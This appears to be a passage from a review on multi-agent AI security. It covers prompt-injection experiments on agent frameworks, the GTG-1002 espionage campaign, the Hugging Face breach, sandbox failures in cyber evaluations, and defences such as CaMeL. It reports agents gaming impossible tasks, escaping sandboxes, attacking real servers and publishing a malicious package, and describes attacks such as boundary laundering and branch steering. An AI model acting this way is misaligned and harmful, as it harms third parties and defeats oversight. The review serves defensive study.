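The researchers tried this on AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building agent groups. They used AutoGen in three arrangements. In two of them, Magentic-One and Selector, an orchestrator chooses the next agent, and in the third the agents take turns in a fixed order. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. For each combination of model and arrangement, the main test paired two wordings of the user's request with three false error messages, with ten runs per pairing. The researchers worked in a closed lab and had the harness record when it would have run the hostile code.

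| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

Triedman and colleagues report average success rates of 45% to 64% across the five systems. They seem to have switched AutoGen's averages for web pages and local files. The web page rates in their table average 67%, 70% and 77% for the three arrangements, but the paper gives these as the averages for local files. The attack may therefore have worked better than the reported range suggests.

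Older prompt injections succeeded in at most 1% of runs on the same systems. When the user openly asked for malicious code to be run, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it. Yet groups built on GPT-4o reached the point of running it in 58% to 90% of the web page runs. The two Gemini models never refused the open request and carried it out about 40% of the time, so their groups are weaker evidence that safe parts can form an unsafe system.

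A group of agents can act unsafely even when one of them is cautious. In one run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file agent wrote some itself, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognized the code as malicious and put warnings in it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then gave the order to run it.

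A more capable orchestrator can make attacks more likely to succeed. In a separate test of data theft on Crew AI, attacks succeeded in 18% to 65% of runs with GPT-4o as the orchestrator, compared with 3% to 42% with GPT-4o mini. Triedman and colleagues suggest that the stronger model completed the attack's several steps more reliably.

The experiment has no single-agent results, so it can't show that a group is more vulnerable than one agent. The older injections and the open requests also went to groups, and the low rates for the older injections show only that the false error message is a better attack. A single agent that can both read files and run code might act on the same message, in which case the effect would be inherited. The lost refusals and warnings are better evidence that interaction mattered, but they come from individual runs. All four models date from 2024, so the percentages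 are not estimates for current products.

### GTG-1002: an espionage campaign divided into routine tasks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real operation that relied on dividing up the work. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group it calls GTG-1002, which it considers Chinese and state-sponsored. The group had targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

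The human operators chose the targets and connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to standard security-testing tools. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while the operators approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack. Claude also exaggerated some findings and invented others, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims.

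The campaign ran on a commercial product, and Anthropic doesn't report that any safeguard was switched off. Claude's training to avoid harm was active but failed to stop the attacks. Monitoring detected the campaign because the activity was so sustained, and Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them over the next ten days. Anthropic also says it improved its classifiers for cyber misuse, but doesn't say which classifiers were running during the campaign or what they flagged.

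Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, treats the campaign as a clear case of safety failing to carry over from single agents to a group. He cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors that follow one agent at a time fail against attacks split into harmless-looking tasks. This division does fit the review's definition of an effect created by composition.

But one part also failed on its own. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and Claude accepted this. Email assistants made the same mistake when they acted on false claims that a manager had approved a request. Dividing the operation into tasks made a difference only if a single agent, given the entire operation with the same cover story, would have refused. Anthropic reports no such test. Even if the agent would have refused, the operators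 might not have needed a group, because a single agent that received the tasks in separate sessions would also not have seen the whole operation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in to several OpenAI models, chiefly one built for internal research. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they all installed software from the same server. Some had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. While looking for a way to cheat, they discovered they could leave each other messages on that server.

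METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated what followed with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass impossible tasks.

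One agent found exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them. It later found a way to make one of Hugging Face's servers reveal data. After another agent reproduced the method and posted it, hundreds of agents abandoned other projects to join in. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents eventually ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had turned off several safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents ran without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests, the system prompts used in products or the automatic review of actions. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* adds that monitoring meant to catch agents acting outside their sandbox was also off. The agents got past the sandbox and the network restrictions, which remained in place along with some security alerts. An alert on June 27 had led staff to an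 earlier message board, but they decided the test could continue. It was July 19 before OpenAI detected the activity that led it to discover the attack.

The company says its production guardrails would have recognized the incident as unsafe. METR didn't assess that claim because its investigation didn't cover the effectiveness of safeguards.

Much of this was a failure of individual parts, because the agents were already unsafe before they found one another. In May, an agent stuck on an impossible spreadsheet task tried on its own to break through the software server and reach the internet. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

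Interaction between agents probably made things much worse. The lone attempt in May failed, but within three weeks other agents had reached the internet with the same general kind of attack, partly using information from an early message board. METR judges that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done some of what the July group did. For example, some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the others useful information.

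The group may also have influenced its members' choices. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it, although agents recognized that the attack was outside their assignment. Anderson quotes one agent that gave "peers doing it" as its reason for continuing. He also warns that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. The high participation rate therefore doesn't show that the board corrupted well-behaved agents.

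Another possible explanation is that, among tens of thousands of separate agents, a few may have found a rare flaw without help. In July, two agents independently gained control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. A removal test would run the same number of agents on the same tasks with the message board blocked. METR couldn't do this because it had no access to the main model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved.

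On the available evidence, the group of agents in the Hugging Face attack amplified the effects of ordinary failures in the individual agents, their isolation and the response to an alert. The attack is therefore weak evidence that agents which are safe alone become dangerous together.

### When another agent lowers the risk

Interaction can also make r₁ smaller than r₀. Yang and colleagues stress that the same arrangement may raise or lower risk, depending on the models, their roles and what the system has to protect. Review by a second model can help. Meta's AlignmentCheck, for example, flagged most of the successful attacks in replayed runs.

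A reviewer helps only if the system enforces its verdict. In the AutoGen run where the coding agent refused, the other agents could still do the work without it. An integrator can prevent this by sending the reviewer's verdict to the harness, which then blocks any rejected action so that no other agent can overrule the refusal.

Anderson recommends running monitors on a different model from the agents they watch, preferably one from another family, because copies of one model may fail in the same situations. This only reduces the problem, since judge models from different vendors can also miss the same errors.

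Dividing authority can limit the damage after an agent fails. During the Hugging Face attack, one GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a production server and obtained temporary credentials for it. OpenAI reports that the credentials let the agent read information about that server, but that Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. This limit blocked only one route, because other agents found more powerful credentials.

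The agents in the false-error experiment also had separate powers, with one reading files and another running code. This gave little protection because the orchestrator passed requests from one to the other without checking where the requests came from. Yang and colleagues argue that later checks can work only if each handoff preserves information about a request's origin, purpose and authority.

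Cooperation doesn't always make agents more capable attackers. Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment in which a coordinated group of agents found about as many software flaws as separate agents that processed the same amount of text. He expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where a group can act on several fronts before defenders respond, but the experiment didn't measure this. He also cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of harmful ideas between agents is currently easy to mitigate, but he suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate.

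Groups of agents don't always do better than single agents in direct comparisons. Anderson reports that Shen and colleagues found that organizations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model alone. An integrator who adds a reviewer or divides up the work can check the effect by running the same attacks and ordinary tasks with one agent and with the group, using the same tools and budget.

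## Guarantees that survive composition: information-flow rules and CaMeL

Agents in a group often pass on text or authority without any record of where it came from. Computer security researchers have studied such handovers since the 1980s and found that connecting two secure systems destroys many security properties but preserves some. The surviving properties matter to integrators because ordinary software can enforce them through information-flow control, which labels data by source and sensitivity and restricts where data with each label may go.

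### Noninterference

Suppose a program takes a public input x and a secret input y, and produces a public output f(x, y). The program has noninterference if

f(x, y₁) = f(x, y₂)

for every x and every pair of secrets y₁ and y₂. Someone who sees only the public side then learns nothing about the secret. A payroll program that publishes the average salary fails this test, even if it never prints anyone's individual salary.

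The same idea applies to trust. If y is untrusted text and f is the agent's action, noninterference means that no web page or email can change what the agent does. An agent that has to act on what it reads can't fully meet this standard, so designers of practical systems aim for a weaker one.

Many programs also make random choices, so one input can lead to several outputs. McCullough (1987), in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property*, extended noninterference to such systems. In its simplest form, generalized noninterference compares the sets of public outputs that can occur:

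P(x, y₁) = P(x, y₂)

McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that connecting systems with this property can produce a combined system that lacks it. This can happen even with two machines that exchange only single bits.

Machine A receives a secret bit s from its user. It picks a random bit k and sends it secretly to machine B. Machine B picks its own random bit r and secretly sends that back. Each machine then publishes one bit:

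a = s ⊕ k ⊕ r

b = k ⊕ r

The symbol ⊕ gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Someone who sees only a can't work out s, because k could have been 0 or 1. Someone who sees only b can't work out k, because r could have been 0 or 1. Both machines therefore pass when tested separately. But anyone who sees both a and b can calculate a ⊕ b = s, because the random bits that hide each machine's secrets cancel out.

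### Restrictiveness

*A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes a stronger property called restrictiveness, which does compose, meaning that connecting restrictive systems gives another restrictive system. Roughly, a restrictive system must still be able to continue with the same public behaviour after any secret input arrives. It can adjust its later secret outputs to compensate for a different secret input, but not its earlier ones.

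Machine A fails this test. It has already sent k when r arrives, so a different r would force it to publish a different bit. Generalized noninterference misses the problem because it only requires that some other run exists in which a stays the same. In that run, A would have had to send a different k before receiving r.

The example also depends on a loop, since B's reply affects what A publishes. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proves McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition when there is no such feedback, and gives a method of connecting systems that preserves it when there is. Noninterference is therefore easier to preserve when an integrator joins parts in a one-way chain. Most agents have feedback, however, because the harness adds every tool result to the text the model uses to choose its next call.

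### Promises that depend on assumptions

Assume-guarantee reasoning makes the conditions of a promise explicit. A component M promises a guarantee G only while a condition C holds in its surroundings, which engineers write as ⟨C⟩ M ⟨G⟩. If another component H always provides C, the two together provide G:

⟨true⟩ H ⟨C⟩ and ⟨C⟩ M ⟨G⟩ imply ⟨true⟩ H ∥ M ⟨G⟩

Here ∥ means the components run together. For example, a database may be guaranteed never to reveal one customer's records to another, provided the login system identifies customers correctly. An integrator can rely on that guarantee after checking the login system. If the login system confuses two customers, the database reveals the wrong records without violating the guarantee. Meta SecAlign's low attack rates likewise depend on the harness labelling untrusted text correctly.

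The rule needs more care when two components each rely on the other's guarantee, because both could then fail without either failing first. Engineers usually deal with this by proving that neither component can fail before the other does. That works for properties that a single run can violate, such as "no payment without approval". But noninterference compares different runs, so a single run can't show a violation. *A general theory of composition for a class of "possibilistic" properties* notes that information-flow properties of this kind fall outside a standard composition principle for that reason, and develops a separate theory for them.

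Any such guarantee is also relative to a policy, which defines exactly what users without clearance must not discover (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997). A proof that a system enforces its policy therefore doesn't show that the policy forbids the right things.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) applies these ideas to AI agents. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, mainly at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, presented it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison welcomed it, having seen alarmingly little progress towards a robust solution in the previous two and a half years.

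*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's main parts. A privileged model reads the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trusted, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. It never receives emails, web pages or other tool results. A quarantined model reads those but has no tools. The plan calls the quarantined model like a function, for instance to extract a name from an email. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

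The interpreter also attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value to record the value's sources and who may read it. When the plan combines two values, the interpreter gives the result both values' labels. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python checks the labels on the arguments and allows or blocks the call.

Take the earlier request to read a colleague's latest email, find the file she wants and send it to her with a short reply. If the colleague is called Mina, the privileged model might write this simplified plan:

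```
email = latest_email(sender="Mina")
wanted = quarantined("Which file does this email ask for?", email)
file = find_file(wanted)
reply = quarantined("Write a one-sentence reply.", email)
send_email(to=contacts["Mina"], body=reply, attachment=file)
```

Suppose Mina's email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The quarantined model may follow it, but it can only return text, which the interpreter stores in "wanted" or "reply". The plan has no step that forwards the inbox, and the privileged model never reads the instruction, so it can't add one.

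An attacker could instead make the quarantined model return the name of the salary file. The plan's steps would stay the same, but it would attach the wrong file. If the policy requires that the recipient be allowed to read every attachment, and Mina isn't allowed to see salaries, the interpreter blocks the outgoing email. The policy could also require that the address come from the user's contacts, which would stop a different plan that took the address from the email itself.

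### What still gets through

Separating planning from reading gives control-flow integrity, which means the agent can make only the tool calls in a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can still affect the arguments of those calls and determine which branch of the plan runs.

False content therefore remains a problem. If an attacker has taken over Mina's account and asks for a file she may read, every label is correct and the interpreter sends the file. If a web page gives the wrong opening time for a museum, the agent reports the wrong time because CaMeL cannot check facts.

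A policy can also be wrong. If the integrator forgets that a calendar invitation sends its text to every guest and writes a policy only for email, data can still leak through invitations. A policy can also be too strict. Users may want to send Mina a file that she can't yet open, and if the agent blocks them too often, someone may switch the policy off.

The interpreter itself may have gaps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a formal model of agents and information flow, found that CaMeL's tracking can miss some dependencies. Suppose a plan sets x to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the interpreter never runs the line that would have changed x, so x can keep its trusted label even though its value depends on the email. *The LLMbda Calculus* also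 found that CaMeL leaks information when it retries a plan after a policy failure, because the failure can depend on protected data.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose flexible types and use of exceptions make it hard to analyze a plan before it runs. A language designed to track information flow could rule out more errors, though developers would have to learn it.

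Peters-Gill and colleagues also compare CaMeL with a probabilistic version of noninterference. This version requires that changes in untrusted input leave the probabilities of the agent's actions and outputs unchanged, except where the changes stop the agent from finishing. Control-flow integrity is weaker because it lets untrusted data determine which of the plan's existing branches the agent follows.

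### The cost in completed tasks

Early accounts suggested that CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness only slightly. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as eliminating nearly all prompt injection attacks on AgentDojo, with task performance comparable to that of an undefended agent.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger drop in performance when they used CaMeL in groups of agents. They tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that an orchestrator divides among four other agents. Putting CaMeL on every agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models and 13.4 points across the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. These figures come from 112 tasks, excluding 29 that no agent could have completed as written.

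They saw a similar pattern on MultiAgentDojo, their multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Without CaMeL, the agents completed 71.0% of ordinary tasks on the original benchmark and 71.7% on the multi-agent version, so dividing the tools among agents didn't make the tasks harder on average. Adding CaMeL substantially reduced the completion rate, though less for the two strongest models than for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The size of the reduction therefore depends heavily on the model and the task.

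Most of the failures happened because a CaMeL agent has to write its plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can respond to an unexpected error message by making another call, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already contains that call. In several AssetOpsBench runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested date range and returned data for a nearby one. The orchestrator continued with the wrong data because its plan had no step to check the dates.

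The integrator also has to describe the exact format of every tool's output, because the privileged model must write code that handles results it never sees. The researchers had to add these descriptions to both benchmarks. This is a modest one-time job for a fixed set of tools, but a bigger burden for a product whose users connect their own.

Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers who openly accept this kind of loss. Their designs make agents more secure by preventing them from carrying out arbitrary tasks. That trade-off is more reasonable for an agent that processes invoices than for an assistant whose main appeal is that it can do anything.

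### Secure agents that become insecure together

CaMeL protects a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues show that the protection can fail when one CaMeL agent calls another. They built a group with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running CaMeL with GPT-5.2 and no extra policies. The user asked the agents to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

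Neither the database agent's privileged model nor the orchestrator's received the planted instruction, so both agents followed their original plans. The orchestrator's plan then inserted the summary into the sentence "Send this summary to Julie via Slack" and passed the sentence to the notification agent, which treats whatever the orchestrator sends as its user's request. The notification agent's privileged model therefore treated the planted instruction as part of a trusted request and wrote a plan that included an additional email.

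The researchers call this boundary laundering. Each agent met its own guarantee, but the notification agent's guarantee depended on its request containing only trusted text. The orchestrator did not guarantee that, so a condition of the assume-guarantee rule was not met.

They also prove a general version for any group of two or more agents that call each other as tools in a tree, where at least one tool returns untrusted data. They assume that users can ask an agent to call any of its tools and use the result in a later call. If the agent that reads untrusted data has a child, the user can ask it to pass the data to the child in a request. If it has a parent, the parent can receive the data and put it in a second request to the same agent. In both cases, untrusted text shapes a plan. The proof shows that some user request leads to this failure, not that most do.

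Their repair, multi-CaMeL, splits every call between agents into an instruction field, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and a data field, whose contents that model can refer to by name but cannot read. In the Slack example, the orchestrator would send the instruction "Send the supplied summary to Julie via Slack" and put the summary in the data field. The interpreter blocks any call whose instruction depends on a tool result, and it keeps the labels on data that moves between agents.

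This guarantee does compose for groups arranged in a tree. Every agent's plan depends only on its instruction and other trusted information, and every instruction comes from a plan higher in the tree. So if you replace each call to an agent with that agent's plan, all the way down, you get one large plan that depends only on the original user's request and other trusted information. The argument assumes that the interpreter detects every dependency on a tool result. Multi-CaMeL builds on CaMeL's interpreter, so it has the same gap with conditions in a plan.

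The table shows attack success rates for 949 attacks per model on MultiAgentDojo.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Using CaMeL on each agent stopped nearly all the attacks, and every attack that still succeeded involved boundary laundering. But the tests used fixed attacks from AgentDojo. An attacker who knew about the weakness could write instructions meant to survive being passed between agents, so the 0.5% may greatly understate the danger. For the same reason, Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the 0.0% for GPT-5.5 without CaMeL as general immunity.

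On AssetOpsBench, the task completion rate was 3.2 points lower with multi-CaMeL than with CaMeL applied to each agent, or 0.85 points lower with the two strongest models. Most of the drop in task completion therefore comes from adopting CaMeL at all. Multi-CaMeL doesn't yet cover groups of agents that share a memory, write to each other directly or pass messages in a loop.

### Checking a plan before it runs

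CaMeL checks its policies at each tool call, so if the last step of a long plan breaks a rule, the agent has already done everything before it. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team's agent that may disconnect a computer from the network only with approval. If the plan never asks for approval, the agent could analyze an alert at length and then fail at the final step.

CaMeLoT, their extension, checks the plan first. It turns the Python code into a finite map of the states the plan can reach, with labels for the tools called and the sources of each argument. Software called a model checker then tests every path against rules in temporal logic, which can express order and time. For example, the rule

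AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

means that on every path, at every point (AG), a payment must have neither a recipient nor an amount that derives from untrusted data. Other rules can require something to happen eventually, such as closing every ticket that the agent opens. CaMeL's own policies can't naturally express a rule of that kind, because they look at one call at a time.

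If a plan fails, the model checker returns a path that breaks the rule, and the privileged model uses it to write a better plan. The check doesn't run any tools, so there is nothing to undo. It treats a loop as if it could stop after any number of rounds, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. It also can't evaluate facts that appear only at run time, such as who may read a file, so CaMeL still checks those during the run.

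CaMeL partly answers the earlier objection to plan checks, that an agent may not know its steps in advance, by requiring the agent to write down all its steps before it starts. Someone still has to choose the rules, though. CaMeLoT can use a language model to draft some of them from the user's request, but if the model mistranslates the request, the resulting proof would be correct but would cover the wrong rule.

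### Agents that use a screen

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Planning in advance seems least suited to these agents, since they normally look at the screen before every click. In the adapted system, the privileged model writes a plan with many branches. At each stage, a quarantined model describes the screen, another call checks whether a predicted condition is true, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

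These plans average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The researchers report that the design retained up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

That figure needs some unpacking. The table covers task sets that, judging by their sizes, contain the tasks each agent had solved without CaMeL.

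| Agent | Tasks | Solved with one plan | Solved with at least one of five plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 60 | 41.7% | 65.0% |
| OpenCUA 32B | 76 | 28.9% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 28.4% | 56.9% |

Claude's 57% was measured by giving the agent five plans per task and counting the task as a success if any plan worked. A real user would need some way to pick the right plan. With one plan per task, Claude's figure was 28.4%.

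The reported improvement of up to 19% for small models has a similar explanation. CaMeL was allowed up to three plans per task, while the undefended UI-TARS seems to have had one attempt, and both totals include 30 tasks that the benchmark scores as successes by default. Without those 30, UI-TARS solved 60 of 339 tasks undefended and 51 with a single CaMeL plan. This loss is small for such a strict design, though a more capable planning model probably helped, since the researchers found that the planner mattered more than the agent that looks at the screen.

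The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Foerster and colleagues also adapted Fides, a Microsoft system that calls its planner again after every step but hides untrusted results from it. With five attempts, it solved a similar share (66.7%) of the 60 UI-TARS tasks, but used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent because the planner rereads the full history each time.

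Attackers can exploit the branches in a plan, which the researchers call branch steering. For example, many plans include a step to close cookie notices. An advertiser can design a banner that looks like one, and the agent then clicks on it and lands on the advertiser's site. This doesn't violate control-flow integrity, because the click was in the plan. Data policies offer little help, because the screen coordinates of a click don't indicate what it will do.

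Foerster and colleagues tried two additional checks. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code stopped simple banners but not interactive ones. Asking a different model to confirm each click failed against banners with specially altered pixels, even when the check was strict enough to raise many false alarms. The attacker is still limited to actions already in the plan. It is fairly easy to exploit a routine step such as closing a cookie notice, but much harder to coordinate several deceptions so that a plan sends money to the wrong account.

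### When the deterministic control is misconfigured

A deterministic control is also a component that depends on assumptions. Network isolation is one of the simplest controls, because a machine without an internet connection can't attack anyone outside. In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that models had reached real organizations during tests because the isolation was missing. The outside testing company Irregular had supplied or run the environment in all these tests.

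Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they must break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

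In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. It attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognized that the system was real but continued. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 found instructions in the simulation telling employees to install a software package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company whose scanner installed new packages to check them for malware. Anthropic believes the scanner treated PyPI packages as safe to install, which was another false assumption. Claude obtained the company's credentials and used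 them to go further. Early in the run, it had noted that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself it was still in a simulation.

An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realized that the system was real.

Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public products to measure what the models could do. It says this is safe only if the test is properly contained. Removing the safeguards therefore relied on isolation that nobody had checked well enough. Anthropic also says its public safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. It regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, but calls the lengths to which Mythos 5 went "short of ideal behavior".

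A Meta spokesperson said that a misconfiguration by Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet" (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, CNN). The model, Muse Spark, then exploited a vulnerability at another company. Irregular described this as the same problem that Anthropic had reported, with no sandbox escape. Meta had assumed that the environment restricted access as intended until Irregular told it otherwise. Meta promised a full retrospective.

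Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model had accessed three websites it believed were within the scope of the test, according to a statement quoted in TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* adds that one fictional target had the same name as a real company, and that Gemini guessed a password at that company. For the other two, it found credentials in public repositories. The false assumption here was that anything the model could find under the target's name was part of the exercise.

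According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it hadn't needed to announce the incidents because Gemini stopped each time and its safety checks had worked as intended. That is a generous reading, because Gemini stopped only after it had entered the systems, which isolation is meant to prevent.

OpenAI disclosed a similar case, in which its model attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). One supplier's mistake thus affected four developers, because a fault in a shared component reaches every customer that uses it.

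### Hardened models and controls together

The damage an integrator should expect from injections can be written as

expected loss = number of attempts × success rate × loss per success

Hardening a model mainly lowers the share of attacks that succeed, while controls mainly limit the loss from each success, though a rule that blocks a whole type of attack also brings that attack's success rate to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent receives 1,000 hostile emails a year and hardening cuts the success rate from 20% to 2%. Then 20 attacks succeed instead of 200, which may still be far too many if each one exposes the whole mailbox. If a policy allows the agent to send files only to people who already have permission to read them, most of the 20 will expose little.

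Repeated attempts sometimes got past even SecPO, the successor to Meta SecAlign. A correctly written permission check, by contrast, returns the same result on the 800th attempt as on the first.

Even with these controls, a model's resistance to prompt injection matters. When CaMeL uses its quarantined model to identify which file an email requests, a model that ignores injected instructions is more likely to return the right one. CaMeL treats its models as black boxes, so an integrator can choose a hardened one for this role. The published tests don't show how much this would help, because GPT-5.5's attack success rate on MultiAgentDojo was zero both with and without CaMeL.

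*Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that if a sandbox permits email at all, an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL's policies can block that message because they check where its contents came from. But if the harness runs on a machine with an open connection that CaMeL doesn't control, the policies don't apply to traffic over that connection.

In the test incidents, the models' training gave some protection when a control failed, but not enough to replace a working network block. Anthropic's three models had their usual safety training, but only the newest stopped when it recognized a real target, and by then it had already broken in. Anthropic cautions against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

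An integrator should therefore test each protection with the other one removed. To test the model, the integrator can switch off the controls in a harmless copy of the system and count the forbidden calls the model attempts. To test the controls, the integrator can replace the model with a simple script that requests every forbidden action. Before a capture-the-flag exercise, that script would only need to try opening a public web page, and the exercise shouldn't start if the page loads.

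## How standards and law treat tested components

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. It carried a guidance unit that had worked well on Ariane 4. As with the missing network isolation in the AI tests, people relied on an assumption about the component's surroundings that nobody had properly checked.

### Ariane 5

The unit, an inertial reference system, measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the failed conversion of a 64-bit value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The value was too large because Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 early in the flight. The unit reported an error and shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran identical software and had already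 shut down for the same reason. The main computer then interpreted the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

The calculation had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it continued during flight so that the launch team could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 didn't need this, but the project kept the feature, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

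Engineers had looked for this type of error and found seven variables that could cause it. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, believing that those three either couldn't grow too large or had a wide safety margin. The supplier followed the specification it received, but the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of it. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used flight-path data to check the three unprotected variables.

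A test of the whole system could still have caught the error, but the project's simulations of the complete flight replaced the real units with software that imitated them. The Inquiry Board saw a "definite risk" in assuming that separate tests, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated the unit for its new role. It also wanted suppliers of critical equipment to declare operating limits. The Board recommended testing the complete system with realistic inputs and as much real equipment as possible, according to ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*.

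### Reusing evidence in cars and smart cards

Car makers often buy parts that suppliers developed without a specific car in mind. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context" and has a procedure for it.

Suppose a company makes a chip for steering systems. It doesn't know which cars will use the chip, so it writes down the safety requirements it expects and its assumptions about the rest of the car, then develops and tests the chip against them. One assumption might be that a separate circuit will reset the chip within ten milliseconds if it freezes. The integrator that buys the chip has to check each assumption against the actual car, as in assume-guarantee reasoning. If the car has no reset circuit, the integrator can add one, have the chip changed, or show that the difference doesn't affect safety.

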